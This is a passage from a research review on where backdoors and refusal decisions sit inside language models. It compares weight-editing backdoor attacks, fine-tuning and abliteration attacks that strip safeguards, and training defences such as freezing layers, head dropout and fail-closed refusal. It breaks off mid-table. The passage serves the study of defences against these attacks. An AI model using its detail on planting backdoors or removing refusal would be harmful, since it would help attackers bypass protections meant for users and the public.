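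The other studies don't settle the question. Zeng and colleagues edited only the final layer in their main experiments, so they have no edits to earlier layers to compare with. Wang and colleagues do not report which layers the successful edits changed.

### Access to the readout, without a bottleneck

Zeng and colleagues give two reasons for editing the last layer, neither of which requires the layer to contain a decision bottleneck. First, the model has gathered more information about the context by that point, which can make the trigger easier to recognise. Second, the layer's output has the most direct effect on the next token's logits.

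Liu and colleagues' measurements support the first reason. Early layers represent each token mostly on its own, so the trigger looks much like its close variants. In one run on Llama-3.2 1B, the trigger was 1.5 to 5 times as distinct as those variants at the model's input and 60 times as distinct after the final layer. An edit near the end can therefore use the separation that earlier layers have already produced.

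The neurons used for a backdoor don't need to matter for ordinary answers. Zeng and colleagues could silence 128 neurons at once in the final layers of two of their models with very little change to normal predictions, and they needed only six or seven for the backdoor. For an attacker, the final layer is almost the opposite of a bottleneck, because it has spare components with a direct route to the output.

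One of Liu and colleagues' runs supports the same conclusion. The AI editor rewrote a single neuron in the final layer of Llama-3.2 1B, changing 6,144 of the model's 1.24 billion weights. The trigger then worked on at least 99.8 percent of positive reviews from both sites, and no benchmark score changed by more than 0.2 points. If that neuron had been part of a bottleneck for ordinary answers, overwriting it should have done more damage.

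Tanveer's edit to Phi-2 changed weights only in the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output projection, the matrix that computes logits. It left all attention heads and MLP neurons unchanged, which is good evidence that an attacker can plant a backdoor without editing the components that normally make a model's decisions. The edit also shows that useful changes aren't confined to the last layers, since the embedding comes before the first one.

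To plant a backdoor, an edit must respond to the right input as well as reach the readout. On GPT-2, Phi-2 and Phi-4-mini, Tanveer compared guided edits with random changes and with a search that learned from trial and error. Only the guided edits produced the marker text.

An edit at the readout is also limited in what it can plant. Lazarus needs about one neuron for each token it plants, so a longer text requires a larger edit. A backdoor that subtly weakened any program the model wrote could not rely on a fixed list of tokens. It would have to influence how the model plans its answer, and the final layer may be a poor place to do that.

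### Counting dormant neurons

Tanveer did not find that models with more spare neurons were easier to backdoor, although one might expect this if an attacker needs such neurons. Tanveer counted spare neurons as rows in the weight matrices where at least 80 percent of the weights were close to zero.

| Model | Rows of mostly tiny weights | Exact text in the main run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 37.5% | No |
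| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.0% | No |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.34% | Yes |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.009% | Yes |

We also can't conclude from these models that more dormant rows make an attack harder. Gemma 2 2B produced the text with other triggers, so its result in the main run is weak evidence about the model in general.

Small weights are also a poor guide to whether removing a neuron would change anything. A neuron with ordinary-sized weights may do almost nothing on normal text, and one with many tiny weights may still matter. Tanveer's finding is therefore a reason not to rank models by how many small weights they have. It doesn't show whether the number of functionally dormant neurons limits an attack like Lazarus. Zeng and colleagues found so many of these neurons that a shortage seems unlikely to be the limit for a short command.

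### Finding a decision doesn't reveal the best place to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a paper on knowledge editing, examined Causal Tracing, a form of activation patching that researchers use to find where a model carries a fact. The layers that Causal Tracing highlighted did not reliably indicate which layer to edit to change that fact.

Suppose activation patching shows that a middle layer carries the information that the Colosseum is in Rome. Someone could still make the model answer "Paris" by editing the weights of a later layer that also affects the answer. The patching result correctly describes how the model normally produces its answer, but editing the middle layer isn't the only way to change that answer.

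Causal Tracing can help an editor choose which token to target even when it doesn't identify the best layer to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* reports that tracing helped reveal the importance of the last token of a fact's subject, and that a leading editing method works better on average when it targets that token.

Those experiments concerned facts, but the argument applies even more strongly to a new backdoor, because the model has no triggered behaviour to trace before the edit. An attacker only needs a place where the model can distinguish the trigger from other input and where a change will affect the output.

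### What "cheaper" means

Planting a backdoor takes data, computing time and skill. Editing the last layers may reduce some of these requirements, but the studies rarely separate the effect of the layer from the effect of the method.

Weight edits can need very little data. The successful AI editor in Wang and colleagues' study used no examples, and Zeng and colleagues got 98.8 percent success on the 8B model from 23 agent sessions, only seven of which contained the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning can also work with little data. Li and colleagues planted backdoors that bypass refusal in five models by training them on 440 examples, 20 of them with the trigger. With the trigger, the models complied with 56 to 96 percent of harmful requests, although one of the five had weak refusals and also complied with most requests without it.

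Both approaches need similarly little computing, at least in small models. Liu and colleagues' AI editor used one consumer graphics card, and the $1.74 covers only the fee for using DeepSeek Flash. Wang and colleagues' poisoned fine-tuning of a 0.5-billion-parameter model needed less than 14 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it would also fit on such a card. They didn't measure the computing used by their AI editors, so their study can't show that editing took less computing.

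Editing only the final layer would probably save an attacker some computation. The edit leaves the output of all earlier layers the same for a given text, so the attacker could compute that output once and reuse it while adjusting the edit. The saving should be larger in models with more layers, but none of the four studies measured it against an edit elsewhere in the model.

Of the things needed to plant a backdoor by editing weights, the skill required has probably fallen most, and AI editors account for more of that drop than late layers do. DeepSeek Flash succeeded in all 18 of Liu and colleagues' runs. In Wang and colleagues' study, a model from the same DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash line reached only 3.5 percent success and cut the edited model's ordinary accuracy from 95 to 76 percent. The tasks and target models were different, but the most obvious explanation for the gap is that the AI editor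 could test its edits in the first study and not in the second.

Only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on Wang and colleagues' language model without that feedback. Edits by the other four AI editors changed the labels of at most 3.5 percent of triggered articles. Wang and colleagues don't have a complete record of the requests, so the 100 percent figure describes how well Astra's finished edits worked and not how often a new request would succeed.

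Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Code, a programming agent, discovered the central idea of Lazarus in February 2026. The researchers then spent months refining and testing it, so the discovery didn't immediately give an unskilled attacker a finished method.

The number of changed weights matters more as a possible clue for a defender than as a burden on the attacker, and it can be misleading. Most of Liu and colleagues' edits changed nearly every number in one matrix by a tiny amount, while the single-neuron edit changed far fewer numbers by much larger amounts. Changing fewer weights also doesn't always cause fewer side effects. On an image classifier tested by Wang and colleagues, one AI editor changed about 30,000 weights and cut accuracy from 92 to 69 percent, while another changed 83,000 and reduced it by only 1.4 points.

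The clearest advantage of weight editing over poisoned fine-tuning is that it changes far less of the model. In Wang and colleagues' language model, fine-tuning altered more than 96 percent of the weights and editing altered at most 0.11 percent, though both reached 100 percent success. Ordinary accuracy was also slightly higher with editing, at 94.5 percent versus 94.0 for one starting model and 95.2 versus 94.9 for another. Those differences are too small to matter much to an attacker.

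### Small edits may not survive compression

Many users run compressed copies of open-weight models, with each weight rounded to one of a limited set of values. This rounding, called quantization, could erase or distort a small edit. Tanveer tested this on six edited models at 8-bit and 4-bit precision.

Only three of the six models (Phi-2, Llama-3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini) reliably reproduced the planted text before rounding, so only those three are useful for testing whether rounding removes it. None of them produced the exact text after rounding, even at the milder 8-bit setting. Phi-2 came closest, with a partial match at 8 bits.

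Very small edits may not survive compression, but users shouldn't rely on it as a defence. Tanveer used a simple form of rounding instead of the compressed formats that people normally download, and didn't test whether the models remained useful. An attacker could also design an edit to survive rounding, or compress the model first and check the backdoor before uploading it. The test didn't compare edits at different depths, so it doesn't show whether late edits are more or less fragile than early ones.

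### The comparison that is missing

Liu and colleagues say that matched tests with fixed layers would sharpen their comparison of edit sites. Researchers would plant the same backdoor in an early, a middle and the final layer of one model, using the same data, editing method and computing budget. They could then adjust each edit until it reached the same success rate, and compare its size, its side effects and the computation it required. They would need to repeat this several times, because edits to the same layer can vary widely. In Liu and colleagues' three final-layer runs on Llama-3.2 1B with movie reviews, the largest change to a matrix ranged from 0.3 to 8.6 percent.

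The closest evidence is Oskin's single-neuron edits, which didn't have to be made in the last layers. But those edits only raised the rank of one word after a cue, so they don't show how depth affects a more complex backdoor.

A second comparison could test whether a backdoor benefits from being planted in a bottleneck or only from having access to the readout. Researchers would plant the same backdoor in three groups of neurons from one late layer: dormant neurons, randomly chosen neurons and neurons that matter for ordinary answers. If the dormant neurons worked as well as the important ones and caused fewer side effects, an attacker would gain nothing from finding a bottleneck first. Based on the results so far, this outcome is likely for short planted texts. We have too little evidence to predict which group would work best for backdoors that have to shape a whole answer.

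## Do fine-tuning attacks on safeguards depend on a bottleneck?

Fine-tuning attacks on safeguards don't seem to depend on a bottleneck. When researchers froze the layers that appeared to control refusal, training on a hundred harmful examples still removed refusal by changing other layers. In five models, attacks confined to the last four layers produced fewer harmful answers than attacks confined to the first four. Ordinary fine-tuning is so cheap that knowing where a bottleneck is would save an attacker little money, though it might help them get around a defence.

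### How researchers measure tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to undo a model's safeguards by tampering. Papers on defences have measured it with different attacks and scores, and a defence can look strong simply because the attack was badly tuned. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test, *TamperBench*, to address both problems. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five with extra defences. For each pair of model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result.

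The harm score comes from StrongREJECT, which rates each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1. A high score means the model complied and its answer was specific and convincing. Hossain and colleagues accepted only results in which the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than a tenth.

Without this limit, a search can favour settings that badly damage the model. Fine-tuning all of Qwen3-8B's weights for maximum harm reduced its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59 to 18 percent. A model in that state would be of little use to a criminal, even if it never refused.

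With the limit in place, every model still scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most severe attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines training on harmful examples with a jailbreak prompt. It averaged 0.84 and scored highest on 14 of the 21 models. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 when it trained only a small adapter. Three other attacks that trained on harmful examples averaged 0.76 to 0.79.

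In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, altering internal vectors while the model ran was a comparatively mild attack. Training on harmless data also weakened safeguards, so a developer can damage them by accident. Size didn't protect the two larger models Hossain and colleagues tested. Training a small adapter brought Llama-3 70B to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

### How the defences fared

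Hossain and colleagues applied seven published defences to each of three 8B models, and most made little difference. Four of them left the average harm score from malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score in both Llama-3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from 38–46 percent to 7–9 percent, and malicious attacks still produced an average harm score of at least 0.70.

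The remaining method, TAR, trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. It lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 in one model but had no effect in the other two. A version released by TAR's developers reduced the worst score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18 percent before any attack, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model.

Some defences did better against a weaker attack, with only 2 percent harmful training data. With tuned settings, the Booster defence cut Qwen3-8B's harm score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But against full-strength fine-tuning, the tuned defences still allowed scores of at least 0.82. They might therefore help a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data limit the damage from a few harmful examples, but they offer little protection once an attacker has the weights.

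Defences have often performed worse in independent tests than their developers claimed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best lasted only several hundred training steps. One step can use several examples, so the gap is smaller than it appears.

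### Defences built for one kind of attack

An attacker doesn't have to fine-tune. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two attacks that don't use gradients, the values that training uses to adjust each weight. One was abliteration, here a permanent weight edit that removes the refusal direction. The other was prefilling, which supplies the first few words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

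The table compares attack success on one set of harmful prompts for an ordinary Llama-3.1 8B and versions defended by TAR and by SEAM. SEAM trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning damages its general abilities.

| Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |

SEAM made the model refuse more often when nobody attacked it, but provided little protection against abliteration. TAR protected against it much better, but reduced the model's MMLU accuracy from 68 to 47 percent.

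The abliteration figures are higher than a single altered model would achieve, because they count a prompt as a success if any of 96 versions of the edit worked on it. When one version was chosen using separate prompts, the success rate was 58 percent against SEAM and 6 percent against TAR. Someone attacking their own copy can try several versions on each request, but someone republishing the model has to choose one.

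TAR's advantage also depended on the setup. In a second experiment by Kuo and colleagues, abliteration succeeded on 83 percent of prompts against a model defended by TAR. Training a model specifically to resist abliteration lowered that attack's success rate from 99 to 65 percent but left fine-tuning's unchanged at 77 percent. Combining this training with TAR brought fine-tuning down to 43 percent and abliteration to 67 percent, which gave the model some protection against both attacks but left it far from secure.

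Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they paired attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning. Defences designed for one stage rarely stopped attacks from another. We would expect this if an attacker can change a model's decision to refuse in several ways and each defence blocks only some of them.

### Knowledge a model never learned

A defence that strengthens refusal affects whether the model uses its knowledge to answer a harmful request, but leaves that knowledge in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep the knowledge out of the model. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological threats. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8 percent of the documents used in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing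 needed to train a model, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the defences that O'Brien and colleagues added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts how a model processes harmful material, but did not change the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

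An attacker who reverses a model's refusal immediately gets access to information the model has already learned. If the model never learned the information, the attacker has to supply it through training or in the prompt, because there is no decision to reverse and no component whose removal would reveal the answer.

Filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defended models withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. An attacker who can find such passages may not gain much from the model, though, since they could read the passages themselves.

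O'Brien and colleagues used test questions as a proxy for the models' dangerous expertise, so the results don't directly show how much help a real attacker would lose. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can produce durable safeguards when it covers a whole area of science or engineering, but not when it targets a simpler tendency such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. For example, filtering out technical documents wouldn't prevent a model from writing a threatening message, because that requires no specialist knowledge.

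### Freezing the parts that seem to control refusal

If an attack on refusal had to act through a bottleneck, freezing the bottleneck (preventing training from changing its weights) should stop the attack. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), an early test of this idea, found that removing less than 3 percent of the weights in Llama-2 7B could eliminate nearly all refusals while preserving much of the model's general ability. But freezing the weights most important for safety did not protect refusal during fine-tuning.

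After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary, harmless examples, the model complied with 94 percent of harmful requests. Freezing 48 percent of the weights made no difference, and freezing 67 percent reduced compliance only to 89 percent. Freezing helped more with ten training examples, lowering compliance from 53 to 23 percent. Refusal in the original model can therefore depend on a small set of weights even if training can undo it by changing other weights.

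Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, ran a more direct test on six open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They removed refusal by fine-tuning each model on 100 harmful examples, then used activation patching to replace the damaged model's entire residual stream at one layer with the original model's. Patching early layers did almost nothing, but refusal returned abruptly once the patched layer was roughly half to four fifths of the way through the model.

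To test whether protecting the layers up to that depth would stop the attack, Lee and colleagues froze all of them in a fresh copy of each model and repeated the attack. The original models had refused 91 to 100 percent of harmful requests. After the attack, the partly frozen copies refused at most 4 percent, even though most of them had more than half of their layers frozen.

Freezing layers moved the damage to later layers. In Llama-3.1 8B, patching first restored refusal at layer 15 when the attack could change any layer, and at layer 27 or 28 when layers 0 to 17 were frozen. In the other five models, patching first restored refusal two to nine layers above the frozen section when the attack was restricted. Some movement was inevitable, because a frozen layer receives the same input as in the original model, so patching it changes nothing. But the results show that an attack can succeed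 without changing the layers it would normally damage.

Freezing still helped somewhat, as Llama Guard found fewer unsafe answers after the restricted attack in all six models. In OLMo-2 13B, the rate fell from 89–95 percent to 23–63 percent. Many of the remaining answers contained no standard refusal phrase but warned that the request was illegal or unethical. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere gave almost none of this benefit.

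Freezing also worked well against very small attacks. With five harmful examples, Llama-3.1 8B still refused 91 to 96 percent of requests, compared with at most 5 percent without freezing. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. A company could use freezing to limit accidental damage from a few harmful examples in a customer's data, but an attacker can get past it by adding more examples.

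Lee and colleagues also tested sets of middle layers that an earlier paper identified as important for safety. Freezing these layers left refusal rates of 0 to 19 percent in four models, no better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere. The earlier paper tested its defence on backdoor and ordinary training data, not on harmful requests with compliant answers.

### Training only the first or last layers

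In the most useful experiment for judging late layers, Lee and colleagues confined the attack to four layers at one end of the model, again training on 100 harmful examples. The table gives the range over three runs for five of their models.

| Model | Refusals after changing last four layers | Refusals after changing first four | Unsafe answers after changing last four | Unsafe answers after changing first four |
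|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0–1% | 0–3% | 70–75% | 90–94% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0–1% | 0–4% | 3–28% | 77–95% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 10–16% | 5–14% | 4–12% | 50–84% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 57–69% | 1–3% | 1–3% | 78–94% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1–3% | 16–30% | 0–2% | 60–74% |

Changing the last four layers removed most explicit refusals in four of the five models, but only Llama-3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to most requests. Changing the first four layers made all five models produce unsafe answers at least half the time. An evaluation that only looked for refusal phrases would have missed this difference.

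One possible explanation is that late layers can easily suppress the words of a refusal, while the content of the answer depends more on earlier processing. This would fit the backdoor evidence, where editing the final layer works well for changing a label or inserting a short text. But Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the Llama result shows that changing late layers can sometimes be enough. A longer attack or more examples might also make late changes more harmful in the other models.

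### Where fine-tuning changes the model

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal without removing a model's ability to recognise harm. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used harmless data to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of these versions.

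Cao and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in the original models, then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes still separated the two almost perfectly in every version. At the last token before the answer, the separation shrank to a median of 38 percent of its original size in models with weakened refusal, compared with 87 percent in the others.

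Lee and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts also remained distinguishable after training on harmful examples. But models that had never received safety training could distinguish the same prompts almost as well. Much of the ability to recognise harm therefore seems to come from pretraining, which fits what Kazemi and colleagues saw in Qwen3 models before safety training.

The change that Cao and colleagues measured was largest in the last third of the layers, but models with weakened refusal began to differ from the others between 30 and 69 percent of the way through. In five of the eight models, the difference was visible by the halfway point. An audit of only the last few layers could therefore find the largest change but miss where it began.

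Other measurements point to changes before the final layer. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on insecure code began to erode alignment in the middle layers. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) locates the greatest safety-specific change in layers 20 to 26 of a 3-billion-parameter model and layers 15 to 19 of a 7-billion-parameter model. These measurements compare internal vectors, so they show where a change appears but not which weights an attacker would have to alter.

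### Small adapters with broad effects

A fine-tuning attack can have broad effects even when it changes very little of the model. Training on narrow harmful material, such as risky financial advice, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single rank-1 adapter, which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output, could cause it.

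In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated this with Qwen2.5-14B and also produced broad misalignment. A few good examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment and prevent it from returning, but once Rao and colleagues made the good and bad answers similar in length, they could misalign the model again.

They also found little change in how the model handled harmful requests. Emergent misalignment mostly makes a model answer innocent questions badly, so it differs from removing refusal. The small adapter shows that a change in one place can be enough to alter behaviour broadly, but it doesn't show that this place is a bottleneck, because an adapter elsewhere might work just as well.

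In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) provide the best evidence for shared components. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. In each copy, they ranked attention heads by how much each pushed the model's internal state towards misalignment. The same three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies.

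Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After restoring five heads | After restoring random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This is good evidence that separate fine-tuning runs can use some of the same components, at least when they start from the same model. But the test had only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The selected heads were in layers 17 to 22 of 36, but the search covered only layers before 23, so it could not have found any in the last third.

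Haseeb and Tahir restored the heads after training, but didn't test whether the model would still become misaligned if those heads were frozen beforehand. The freezing experiments on refusal suggest that it might, because training could change other parts of the model instead.

Lee and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tried to repair models after an attack. Removing the two strongest directions from the weight changes restored refusal to 76–100 percent in four models. In Llama-3.1 8B, longer training made this repair much less effective, and the repair failed completely against an attack designed to spread its changes over more directions. A fine-tuning attack can therefore work without concentrating its changes in a few directions.

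### What a known bottleneck could save

Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The cost depends heavily on the model and the amount of text. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. Removing refusal from an ordinary chat model should cost much less, since a hundred harmful examples were enough in all six models that Lee and colleagues studied.

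If a fine-tuning attack costs $30, exploiting a known bottleneck instead would save the attacker at most $30, or $1,200 if they would otherwise need 40 runs to find good settings. But an edit aimed at a bottleneck may also need a search, as the 96 versions of abliteration illustrate, and someone first has to find the bottleneck.

Many users would save nothing, because once someone uploads a model without safeguards, others can download it without repeating the attack. The thousands of such models counted by 10a Labs show that this already happens. Abliteration also requires neither collecting harmful answers for training nor a list of important components.

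The resources saved by editing a known bottleneck instead of fine-tuning could matter more for very large models, because training generally needs more memory than running a model or editing a few weights. None of these studies compared the resources the two methods need on a very large model.

Knowing how a model refuses is probably most valuable when a defence makes fine-tuning difficult. SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model, but abliteration avoids that training. A known bottleneck could give an attacker another way to avoid fine-tuning, even if it saved little computing. It would save the attacker no work if the model had never learned the relevant information, because the attacker would still have to supply it.

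## Can training spread a decision over more components?

Training can make refusal survive the loss of the heads, neurons or directions it used to depend on. In the best case so far, a model still refused 99 percent of harmful requests after researchers removed ten refusal directions at once. But researchers have mostly tested these defences against removal. The little evidence on how they hold up under further training is discouraging, and nobody seems to have tested how redundancy affects backdoor insertion.

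### Switching off heads at random

Huang and colleagues designed attention-head dropout to stop refusal from depending on a few heads. On each training pass over a harmful request, each head in every layer has a 50 percent chance of being switched off, so the model has to learn to refuse with the heads that remain. The method doubles the remaining heads' outputs to keep the average total the same. After training, all heads work normally.

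Suppose a refusal needs a total signal of about 10, and dropout during training independently zeroes each attention head on half the passes and doubles its output on the rest. If one head supplies the whole signal, the total is 20 on half the passes and 0 on the other half, when the model fails to refuse. If 100 heads supply 0.1 each, the total stays between 8 and 12 on about 96 percent of passes. Training therefore favours spreading the signal over many heads.

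The full training objective combines harmful and ordinary requests:

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_H}\left[-\log \pi_{\theta,\beta_1}(y \mid x)\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_B}\left[-\log \pi_{\theta,\beta_2}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and π is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to request *x*, so each term penalizes the model for making that answer unlikely. $D_H$ contains 256 harmful instructions and $D_B$ contains ordinary ones, each paired with the model's own response. The dropout rate is 0.5 for harmful requests ($\beta_1$) and zero for ordinary ones ($\beta_2$), and the weight on the harmful requests, α, is 0.2. Huang and colleagues found that lower dropout rates on harmful requests could make the models noticeably less useful.

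They trained Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Qwen 7B and Qwen2 7B this way, then repeated their head-removal experiment. Harmful answers now increased much more gradually as they removed up to 200 heads. They computed a new refusal direction for each trained model before ranking its heads, so the test didn't just target heads that no longer mattered.

The training also made the models more resistant to jailbreak prompts. Four attacks had produced harmful answers 38 to 100 percent of the time, and this fell to at most 2 percent in three of the models and up to 21 percent in Qwen2. Across seven benchmarks, no model lost more than 2.5 points, and refusals of harmless requests rose or fell by less than 2.5 points.

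It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from dropout, because Huang and colleagues did not report results for the same training with all heads switched on. They also silenced heads only while the models were running, and did not test permanent weight edits or fine-tuning attacks.

### Deleting safety neurons during training

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) included the missing kind of control for a similar method in *Addition by Subtraction*. They identified the MLP neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless requests, then deleted them in stages while training the model to prefer safe answers. By the end, the model had to refuse harmful requests without any of these neurons. After training, they restored the neurons, so the finished model had both its original refusal mechanism and whatever the training had added.

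The table shows how well Gemma 2 2B resisted an attack that searches the finished model for safety neurons and deletes them. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean more harmful answers.

| Training | Harm score after the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Safety training, no neurons deleted | 0.52 |
| Safety training, random neurons deleted | 0.50 |
| Safety training, all safety neurons deleted at the start | 0.38 |
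| Safety training, safety neurons deleted in stages | 0.23 |

Extra safety training alone accounts for about 40 percent of the improvement, and deleting random neurons adds almost nothing. This is a reason to doubt how much the randomness in head dropout helps, but the comparison is loose because head dropout disables half the heads at a time, while this control deleted about 5 percent of neurons.

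The staged method lowered the attack's score from 0.71–0.81 to 0.11–0.33 across four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. When the attacker could delete three times as many neurons, the score against the defended models rose only to 0.25–0.39. The method also lowered the score for removing the refusal direction, an attack not used in training, from 0.57–0.80 to 0.05–0.30. MMLU accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points.

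### Building several refusal directions

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) introduced the defence that kept a model refusing after ten directions were removed. Each round of training finds a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing, then trains the model to refuse with that direction and all those found in earlier rounds removed.

After ten rounds of training, removing all ten directions from Llama-3 8B raised the share of harmful answers from 0 to only 1 percent. When training removed only the newest direction in each round, the model could keep using the older ones, and removing all ten raised the share to 97 percent. It is therefore not enough for a model to have several directions that can each cause refusal; it must also be trained to refuse when the others are removed.

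An attacker would search the finished model for a new direction. Coalson and Hong tried this with two search methods. The methods produced harmful answers to 0 and 17 percent of requests in the defended model, down from 92 and 93 percent in the original Llama-3 8B. The defended model answered 92 percent of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, compared with 98 percent for the original.

We can't tell exactly where the new refusals come from. The last five directions were almost inactive on harmful requests, and Coalson and Hong suggest that the model had begun to refuse in ways that a search for directions cannot find. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not measure how widely refusal was spread after their training. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a 7B model in which adversarial safety training moved refusal to an earlier layer without spreading it over more dimensions.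 Resistance to removal is therefore only indirect evidence that more components are involved.

### Longer and more varied refusals

Most refusals are short and formulaic. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this uniformity makes refusal easy to isolate. They trained three models on 5,711 ordinary answers and 4,289 longer refusals, each containing a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason for it.

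| Model | Refusals after abliteration, original | Refusals after abliteration, longer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 21% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14% | 97% |

Abliteration also damaged the retrained models more than the originals. After abliteration, 89 percent of the retrained Llama-2's answers remained coherent, compared with 100 percent of the original's. The smallest retrained model had a perplexity of 49.5 after abliteration, twice that of its abliterated original. This damage deters attackers who want a useful model, and it suggests that refusal had become more entangled with the model's other abilities.

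*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) suggests, based on experiments with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, that training changes the model's activations along relatively few dimensions when nearly all refusals begin with the same few tokens. More varied openings spread the change over more dimensions and made removing a single direction less effective. Varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence, according to the paper.

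### How earlier defences fared in a later comparison

Results from a defence's own developers are weaker evidence than results from others. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retrained six earlier defences on up to eight models and compared them with their own defence. The table shows harm scores (lower is better) and the share of coherent answers for Qwen2.5 7B. ReFAT and ART train a model to keep refusing when a direction is missing, while AMRA disguises the direction.

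| Defence | Direction removal | Automated search for an edit | Prefilling | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 99% |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 99% |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 98% |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 54% |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 100% |

Earlier work found ReFAT much more effective than Brugere and colleagues' comparison did. Young reports that it reduced the success rate of direction removal on Llama-3 8B from 53 to 10 percent. In Brugere and colleagues' comparison, which used an overall score that also penalises poor answers, ReFAT did worse than no defence on five of eight models. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its results.

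AMRA's low harm scores are misleading because nearly half of the model's answers were incoherent. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026), by AMRA's developer, had reported a more modest benefit, with refusal after abliteration improving by 2 points on Llama-3 8B and 15 points on Gemma 2 9B. AMRA also reduced the model's usefulness more on Gemma.

Abliteration depends on a difference between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction. INSEP tries to train that difference away while keeping the model's original answers to both. The results are strong, but they come from INSEP's developers, who used attack prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. They also ran the competing defences at default settings, and tuning improved most defences considerably. On Qwen2.5 7B, INSEP still scored higher overall than the best tuned competitor. The comparison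 did not test the longer-refusal defence.

### Putting the decision in one bit

*Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the safety decision instead of spreading it. It adds a module halfway through Llama-3.2 1B that reduces the decision to a single bit, which anyone running the model can read or set. The model should help when the bit is 1, meaning the request is safe, and refuse when it is 0.

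They first trained the module to classify requests. They then paired each of 9,000 harmless instructions with both a helpful answer and a refusal, and trained the later layers to give the helpful answer when the bit was 1 and the refusal when it was 0. Since the instruction was the same in both cases, the model had to rely on the bit. The table shows the results on XSTest's harmful prompts and on its harmless prompts that look dangerous.

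| How the bit was set | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No bit (original model) | 94.8% | 42.0% |
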